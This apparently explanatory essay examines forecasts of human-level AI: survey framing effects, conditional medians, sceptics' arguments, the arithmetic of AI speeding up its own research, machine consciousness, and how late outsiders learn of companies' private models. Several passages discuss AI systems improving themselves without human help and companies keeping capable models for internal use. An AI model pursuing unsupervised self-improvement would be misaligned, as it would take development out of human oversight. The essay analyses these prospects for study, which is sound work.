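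Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move much earlier. Even so, a one-year change for individual tasks doesn't easily explain a 13-year change in the date by which machines could do all tasks. Researchers seem to have revised their sense of how fast the field was moving overall more than their expectations for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition.

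Experts' individual forecasts still ranged very widely in 2023. The statistical uncertainty around the averaged curve was smaller than in 2022, but only because more people took part. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027.

The respondents to the December 2024 survey answered before OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, the model that did best in Jones and Bergen's test. Researchers then expected a date of 2042, but a survey in late 2026 might well find something different.

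### What wording does to the date

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some were given fixed probabilities and asked in which year HLMI would reach each one, while others were given fixed years and asked how likely HLMI was by then. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second put it at 2057. Because the assignment was random, the difference comes from the form of the question. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Questions with fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

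Perhaps people hesitate to give high probabilities for any particular year, but when they have to name a year for 50%, they choose one they can imagine living to see. Whatever the cause, the gap between the two framings is as large as the change in survey forecasts over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the American research organisation RAND, estimates that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17 years here.

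In 2023 researchers put HLMI and full automation of labour 69 years apart, a much larger gap and one that is harder to defend. HLMI covers every task and full automation of labour covers every occupation, but an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon's, for example, includes reading scans and closing wounds. If machines can do every task that any worker does, they can presumably do every job as well, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI.

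Both of the survey's definitions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey didn't ask about deployment. (Language models did most of the drafting of their review, as it discloses, with people directing and checking it.) Some respondents may still have thought about adoption, since "full automation of labour" suggests offices and factories without people in them.

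The surrounding questions may have mattered too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a difficult case in mind. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't asked about specific occupations first, and only they had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which of these differences accounts for the gap.

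Another calculation in the 2023 survey favours the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked on computer vision for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation of labour. The calculation assumes a constant pace, though, and a projection for one area may not hold for all of them.

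The researchers hadn't worked out the implications of either answer, so there is no reason here to prefer 2047 to 2116, and a newspaper that prints only one of the dates is reporting selectively. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. By his summary, experts see a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents what the researchers told AI Impacts much better than a single year does.

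### A forecast of what a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, instead asks a panel new questions every month. The surveys cover computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also asks superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel gave its latest forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good (90th-percentile) professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run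 as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The year 2050 is a conditional median, and a reader who takes it for an ordinary one will think that the experts expect AGI sooner than they do. To remove the condition, multiply the probability that AGI arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, by the probability that it arrives before 2100 at all:

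0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

So the experts' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The institute also published the years for 25% and 75%, and the same multiplication works for them:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The right-hand column reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date. The superforecasters likewise put the chance by 2047 at about 40%.

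These results are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may be nowhere near the middle on the other. Suppose that a panel has three members:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| F | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' actual forecasts for 2050 is 25%. If D, E and F had answered 90%, 20% and 50% in the second column, both medians would be the same, but the median forecast would be about 48%. Only the individual answers can show whether 40% is too high or too low, so "about 40%" is the most anyone can get from the published medians.

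The question also asks for a forecast of what panelists will say, which isn't quite a forecast of AGI. For another question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster could be certain that 23% of panelists would call the progress rapid and still be certain that those panelists would be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

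The AGI question avoids that mistake because it is about the probability that a majority will accept a system as AGI. But the majority might take years to accept a system that qualifies, or might accept one that doesn't. The system also has to be on sale, so one that a company built and kept for its own use would not count.

These conditions may help explain why the panel's unconditional date is in the late 2050s, while the conference authors' date for HLMI is 2042. The institute's target ought to be easier in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes. The panel also answered 16 months later, when models were considerably better. But different people answered, and the institute's question allows for "never", while AI Impacts' curves don't. People may also become more cautious when a question specifies exactly what has to happen.

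A looser definition can bring the date forward to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The sample is small, and Cybernews accepted people who had contributed only to preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed. A researcher could say that AGI already exists by this definition and still expect HLMI in 2042, because no current machine can wire a house.

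### Machines with experiences

None of these definitions requires a machine to feel anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about that directly in 2024. They surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 838 American adults. Respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and the chance that they never would. The median answers were:

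| Group | By 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| American adults | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The researchers' answers passed 50% between 2034 and 2100, so their median view was also that machine minds are probably decades away. They were more inclined than the public to think that machines will eventually have experiences, but slightly less inclined to expect this soon.

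Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put similar questions to 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. The 90% may be partly due to the choice of respondents, because people who think digital minds are impossible are unlikely to specialize in them.

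The two surveys gave similar results, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a question about work. Two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it has experiences because they have different theories of what produces them. Someone who thinks the right kind of information processing is enough will expect machine minds much sooner than someone who thinks a living body is necessary. A median of 70% may therefore describe a group in which many people are nearly certain one way or the other. No behavioural test can settle whether a machine has experiences, so nobody will be able to check in 2034 whether the 25% was a good forecast.

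### Whose opinion it is

Publishing a paper shows that someone can do AI research, but forecasting is a different skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack it, and may also know little about the economic and political influences on progress. Earlier answers have a mixed record of matching events. In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Where someone studied has no bearing on when machines will outperform people, so at least one group must be drawing on something other than technical evidence, such as the attitudes of the people around them.

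Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually know less about AI than specialists do, and studies differ on which group expects faster progress. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, superforecasters gave an earlier median year for AGI than the experts did. For software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster expected a model to succeed 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Investment writer Joachim Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes another study, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which superforecasters thought a slow scenario for 2030 more likely than the AI specialists did.

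All of these surveys also depend on who bothers to answer. For its fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. The analysts then removed 472 people whom they had invited by mistake. The low response rate wouldn't matter if the people who ignored the invitation held the same views as those who accepted. But suppose that half of those who reply expect HLMI by some particular year, and only 40% of the others would. The share among everyone invited is then

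0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%

which is much closer to the view of the people who said nothing. A researcher who finds talk of human-level machines silly has an obvious reason to delete the email. Someone who worries about them has an equally obvious reason to reply.

Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could only compare groups by characteristics they knew for everyone on the list, which didn't include the opinions of people who never replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, points out that another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4%. Low rates are evidently normal for this profession, so AI Impacts' surveys are respectable by comparison, but their results could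 still be biased.

AI Impacts finds experts through their publications, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the team behind the fourth survey thinks researchers from these companies are probably under-represented as a result. Secrecy has therefore affected which experts are surveyed as well as what they know. The questions about individual tasks make this worse, because they define "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Academics have to guess what such a laboratory could do.

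People at the companies seem to expect faster progress. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the companies' leaders do. Klement reports that in Karger and colleagues' study, only the AI industry specialists thought rapid progress would push economic growth above 4% a year. There were only 27 of them, and Klement suspects they were partly talking up their own investments.

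Company staff might expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased systems, because they have money at stake, or because people who believe in fast progress are the ones who apply for such jobs. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask large samples of both groups the same question, with the same definition, and ideally ask the company staff again after they had left.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research held with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and people from safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show what some insiders think, but nobody can use them to calculate a median for the companies.

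Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Inside information would still give forecasters a better starting point, but outsiders may have less of it in future. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, surveys of people who publish will depend more and more on researchers who have never used the best systems.

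## Why many experts doubt that it is near

Surveys collect dates but seldom the reasons behind them. The sceptics who have published their reasons give different ones. Some think that language models lack something essential, while others expect trouble with reliability, with the supply of computing power, or with AI's ability to speed up its own development. Nearly all of these sceptics are discussing machines that do human work. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that a machine could have a mind, but that is a separate question.

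### Can a machine learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that large language models "will not reach human intelligence" (quoted in Parekh, *AI*). A model that learns to predict the next word learns how people describe the world. LeCun says that to plan an action, a machine also needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes learning one from sources such as video.

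In talks, LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child, who can clear a table, has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as there is in the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text.

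Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people blind from birth reason perfectly well. Some language models also seem to form a rough world model without being explicitly trained to. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's moves changed to match.

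A good experiment also supports LeCun's side. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. So a model can do very well on familiar problems even when its map is wrong. Neither experiment used a leading commercial model, and many of those are now trained on images as well as text.

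If a system built mainly from a language model could do ordinary housework in homes it had never seen, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's premise. He has since left Meta to work on world models. But even if he is right about which method is needed, we can infer little from his argument about how soon it will succeed, because someone might get a world model working next year.

### Half right is not reliable

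Gary Marcus, an emeritus cognitive scientist at New York University, objects to how people measure progress. According to the machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he argued in a May 2026 post that the 50% success rate behind METR's best-known time horizons is a low bar. He added that the tasks are mostly short software tasks, and that some of the improvement may come from attaching symbolic tools to the models.

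How much the low bar matters depends on how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is its 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of ten hours, the rule gives:

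| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

An employer who needs work done properly 99 times out of 100 should therefore trust this model only with tasks of up to nine minutes. Marcus is right that "ten hours" gives the wrong impression.

The same rule also limits the case for scepticism. To do ten-hour tasks at 99%, the model would need a 50% horizon about 69 times longer, or just over six doublings. If horizons doubled every six months, that would take about three years. The demand for reliability would therefore only delay the milestone, unless the remaining failures turn out to be of a kind that longer horizons don't fix.

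Where answers are easy to check, users may not have to wait for a more reliable model. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds. But a model often fails for the same reason each time, and some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be tried three times. An employer who wants the accounts done won't mind whether a neural network or a symbolic tool such as a calculator did the sums, so Marcus's point about tools matters more to people who assume that making the networks bigger will be enough.

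Marcus's case would be weaker if, on varied work outside software, the length of tasks that models can complete with 99% reliability grew as fast as the length they can complete with 50% reliability. It would also be weaker if companies routinely let models do consequential jobs without anyone checking the work.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away, Fortune (2025) reported. Patel began by asking why this would be the decade of agents and not the year of agents. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy uses "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one would hire, whereas many programmers use the word for something much less capable.

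Karpathy's reason comes from his work on self-driving cars. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine of reliability, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He called this a "march of nines" and estimated that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there.

Ord's rule gives a similar result. Each extra nine of reliability cuts the length of task a model can be trusted with by a factor of about ten, so recovering that length takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every six months. Every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says. Whether reaching the required reliability takes three years or fifteen depends on how many nines a job needs and how quickly horizons double.

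Cars are an unusually hard case because a car must be extremely reliable before it can carry anyone without a driver. A company can sell an assistant for drafting letters once it is right 90% of the time (one nine), let customers catch the mistakes, and learn from them. Banking software and surgery are more like driving. A decade may be about right for those and far too long for much office work. Karpathy's forecast would be hard to defend if some broad kind of professional work went from one nine to three (99.9%) within a year.

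He also told Patel that AGI would blend into the economy's usual 2% growth. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz considers this indefensible because it partly denies the premise of AGI. If firms could copy a machine that does any employee's job, something would have to hold growth down to 2%, and it isn't obvious what.

Karpathy counts as a sceptic only by comparison with others in the AI industry. His 2025 estimate of a decade points to 2035. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only seven years later, in 2042, and that target includes physical work. Karpathy disagrees more with people such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself with no human help.

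### Will the computing power run short?

Ord's own doubt about timelines comes from the cost of progress. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines the "scaling laws" that relate the computing power used in training to a model's error in predicting text. In one well-known measurement, the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power, so halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. Companies have kept making progress by spending enormously more each time, and Ord doubts that they can continue to do so.

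AI computing power cannot keep growing as fast as it has recently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If spending on AI computing started at $1 trillion a year and tripled annually, after five years it would reach $243 trillion, about twice what the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips delay the limit for a while, but local opposition to data centres brings it closer. Cunningham and colleagues quote The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

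*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests how progress might slow. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a big jump, but if the jump came from training a larger model, progress may fall back to a slower pace as computing power returns to its trend.

The usual reply is that developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of this gain that range from 3 to 10 times a year. Even a threefold yearly gain would compound quickly without any new chips. Small reductions in prediction error have also come with large gains in what models can do, so needing a million times more computing to halve the error may not be as bad as it sounds.

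However, some of the efficiency gain may itself depend on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that improved methods had cut the cost of training by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but by only 1.5 times at small scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version of this would mean, using the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

C is now the model's ability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power. With T = 10 and A = 5, ability is 50. Raising A to 10 increases ability to 100, but raising A to 1,000 still gives 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better methods. They don't claim that the world works this way, and the methods may suit large scales only because developers have been working at those scales.

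Ord's argument can be tested only once spending on computing levels off, which could happen in the next few years. If models keep improving at the same rate after that, he was wrong about what drives progress.

### Is AI's help to AI research too weak to feed on itself?

The forecasts with the shortest timelines rely on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist better known for being right about solar power, thinks this loop is far too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that on current data it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he acknowledges that he "could be wrong". Cunningham and colleagues had recently published a way to calculate this.

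They call the process self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up with no growth in anything from outside, such as researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The first is how much 1% more research effort improves the efficiency of AI methods. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1%, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) by about 0.065 points. Hardly anyone has measured the middle one, which is how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity. The loop keeps itself going only if each point raises it by more than about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

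A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points of ability. If each point adds 15.4% to research effort, 0.065 points add 1%, which brings another 1% gain in efficiency, and so on indefinitely. If each point adds less than that, each gain is smaller than the one before.

For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. This gives a productivity gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

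Other estimates of the speed-up are much lower. A METR survey of technical workers found 1.4 to 2 times, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by about 1.6 times in early 2026. The same calculation turns each figure into a strength for the whole loop:

| Total speed-up over the 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) |
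|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

Naam's "5 to 10 times" corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, or a speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. He and Anthropic's engineers disagree mainly about how much AI helps a researcher, and there is no good estimate of that. Even the lower estimates may overstate the loop's effect, because research also needs chips for experiments, and a faster engineer still has to wait for those.

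A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At a strength of 0.56, a 1% gain leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the strength stayed at 0.56, AI's contribution would eventually more than double the effect of every improvement that people made. At 0.19, it would add about a quarter. Someone can therefore reject an "intelligence explosion" and still expect very fast progress, as Naam does.

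The weakest point in the sceptics' case is that the 9% is an average over more than a year. If AI's help doubled over just the last four of the 16 points, the gain would be ln(2)/4, or 17% per point, and the threshold would already have been passed. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, and Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's later guess, based on Anthropic's private data, that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

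Public measures are less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, starting when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. A new training method could explain this acceleration without a feedback loop.

Patel expects the loop to get much stronger. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He adds that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

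However, 50 times as much work may not produce 50 times as much progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training would still need 50.5% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency would less than double. This kind of progress stalls until somebody improves the other process, and AI may be worse at that if the results are slow or expensive to check.

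In October 2026, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* applied similar reasoning to large groups of agents working in parallel, and concluded that more agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. He had not softened his view of the loop, but said it should change as the data change. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more hopeful about such groups, citing the 10,000 agents that OpenAI says solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. That example is only one problem, though a very hard one, and its result is easier to check than most.

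Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce a machine that can do everything people do. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in the narrow abilities that improve AI methods than in the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise doubts that automating AI research would quickly lead to general superintelligence. Even a machine that can run a million coding experiments overnight would need much longer to learn how a thousand patients respond to a new drug.

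The companies could do a lot to settle the matter. If they reported that one more ECI point raised research output by over 15%, or that progress had sped up while the number of staff and chips stayed constant, Naam's argument would fail. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much the companies spend on running AI for research.

### Could a machine have a mind at all?

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that better chips or methods would ever produce a mind. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that people wrongly expect consciousness to come with intelligence because the two go together in humans. A computer's program is separate from its hardware and can move from one machine to another, but a brain has no such division. What a neuron does depends on its chemistry and on keeping itself alive. Seth thinks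 the brain's most basic job is to regulate a living body, and experience may depend on that job. A simulated brain might therefore have no experiences, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet.

The best-known reply is a thought experiment in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the chips can't support experience, the person's experience must either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it fades, the person will at some point see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that it is a bright red, and will be wrong about their own experience without being confused in any other way. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes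 that experience depends on the pattern of activity, whatever the system is made of, a view called functionalism.

Seth can answer that the first step assumes too much. Real neurons also clear waste and respond to chemicals drifting past, so a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be a living cell. Chalmers's argument requires only that a replacement be possible in principle, but if a working replacement had to be alive, the argument would not apply to computers. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, but he took seriously the possibility that their successors might be.

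It is hard to say what evidence would count against Seth's view. A patient might come through the surgery and report that everything looked the same, but the chips would produce that report whether or not the patient was experiencing anything. The best evidence would have to come from a theory of consciousness that had been tested successfully on people and animals, and no theory is widely accepted as having met that standard.

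None of this is a reason to expect machines to fail an imitation test. A judge sees only what the machine says and does, and Seth's main point is that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. He can accept that a machine might one day pass even Harnad's total test and still deny that it feels anything. A stronger view is that certain behaviour is impossible without experience, but a machine that behaved that way would challenge that view.

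### Who gains from being believed

Companies attract investors and staff by saying that advanced AI is near. Karpathy warned that many exaggerate what their agents can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is speeding up AI development. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The analyst Michael Spencer noted in the same piece that the latest large investments in new AI firms had gone to those working on self-improvement.

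Sceptics have interests too. LeCun co-founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the world models that he says language models lack. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic methods, and his audience expects him to continue. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* calls him a willing figurehead for the doubters and complains that he keeps comparing AI to a horse that only seemed to know arithmetic. Marcus has also responded to an essay by the journalist Casey Newton that criticised AI scepticism. His response, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, calls some of the essay "dead-on" but the whole badly considered.

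LeCun may have founded his company because he believes the argument, just as people at Anthropic may have joined because they expected fast progress. Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and that interest matters most when the claim can't be checked. Anyone can redo Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with a different speed-up, but outsiders can't repeat the survey of Anthropic's own engineers that produced the fourfold figure it used.

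## Why outsiders learn of private research late

People outside an AI company learn of a new capability some time after the company has it. For most systems whose dates are public, this disclosure lag has been between a few days and ten months. Outside forecasters therefore start from out-of-date information, which matters much less if the lag is steady than if it is growing.

### From training to release

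A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Employees often start using early versions during this second stage. The company then tests the model, announces it and sells access, though some models are never released.

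| Stage | Inside the company | What outsiders can know |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | Staff can see roughly how able the model will be | Which chips and data centres the company has, plus rumours |
| Internal use | Employees use the model for programming and research | Leaks and hints |
| Testing | Staff and a few invited outsiders look for dangers | Very little, since invited testers usually promise confidentiality |
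| Announcement | The company publishes scores and a safety report | Whatever the company chose to publish |
| Release | Customers start using the model | What the model can do, but not how the company made it |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Bill Gates recalls in *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) that in September the company showed him a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right on an advanced school biology exam. He had set OpenAI this challenge in mid-2022 and expected it to take two or three years. From 7 February 2023, people given access to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot were using a version of GPT-4 without knowing it. Most forecasters learned of the model when OpenAI announced it on 14 March. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on it.

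Companies sometimes test models in public under false names. In May 2024, visitors to a website for comparing chatbots found a very good one called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", which OpenAI soon revealed to be GPT-4o. Outsiders learn less about private testing. For many models, nobody has published how much time outside testers had before release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that Claude Opus 4.6 researched and a person spot-checked.

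Outsiders remain behind the company even after it releases a model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. If that is even roughly right, a company can get much more out of a model than its customers can.

### How long outsiders have waited

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives several of the known lags in his essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He says that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining, and that the company kept o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months.

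The ten months run from November 2023, when the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The work may have begun earlier, so ten months is a minimum. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey answered in October of that year, without knowing of a method that would soon make models much better at mathematics and programming. The November reports wouldn't have helped them much, because Reuters described a model that could solve primary-school maths problems.

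In July 2025, days after the International Mathematical Olympiad ended, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the contest's six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them. But Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the company released a different model, GPT-5, in August and planned to hold back the mathematical one for months. Outsiders learned of the capability almost at once but could not try the model on other problems.

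Anthropic was nearly as quick with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing test results about a month after employees began using it, by Shlegeris's account. The company took about as long to disclose Model 2, which it kept for its own use. Training finished in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic disclosed the model in a risk report on 14 August. The report covered events only up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes, so it was a month out of date when it was published. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing its development in general.

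Model 2's lead over the public frontier depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points more than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic didn't bother giving a research tool many general skills. If so, an outsider who knew only the index score would have underestimated how good the model was at research.

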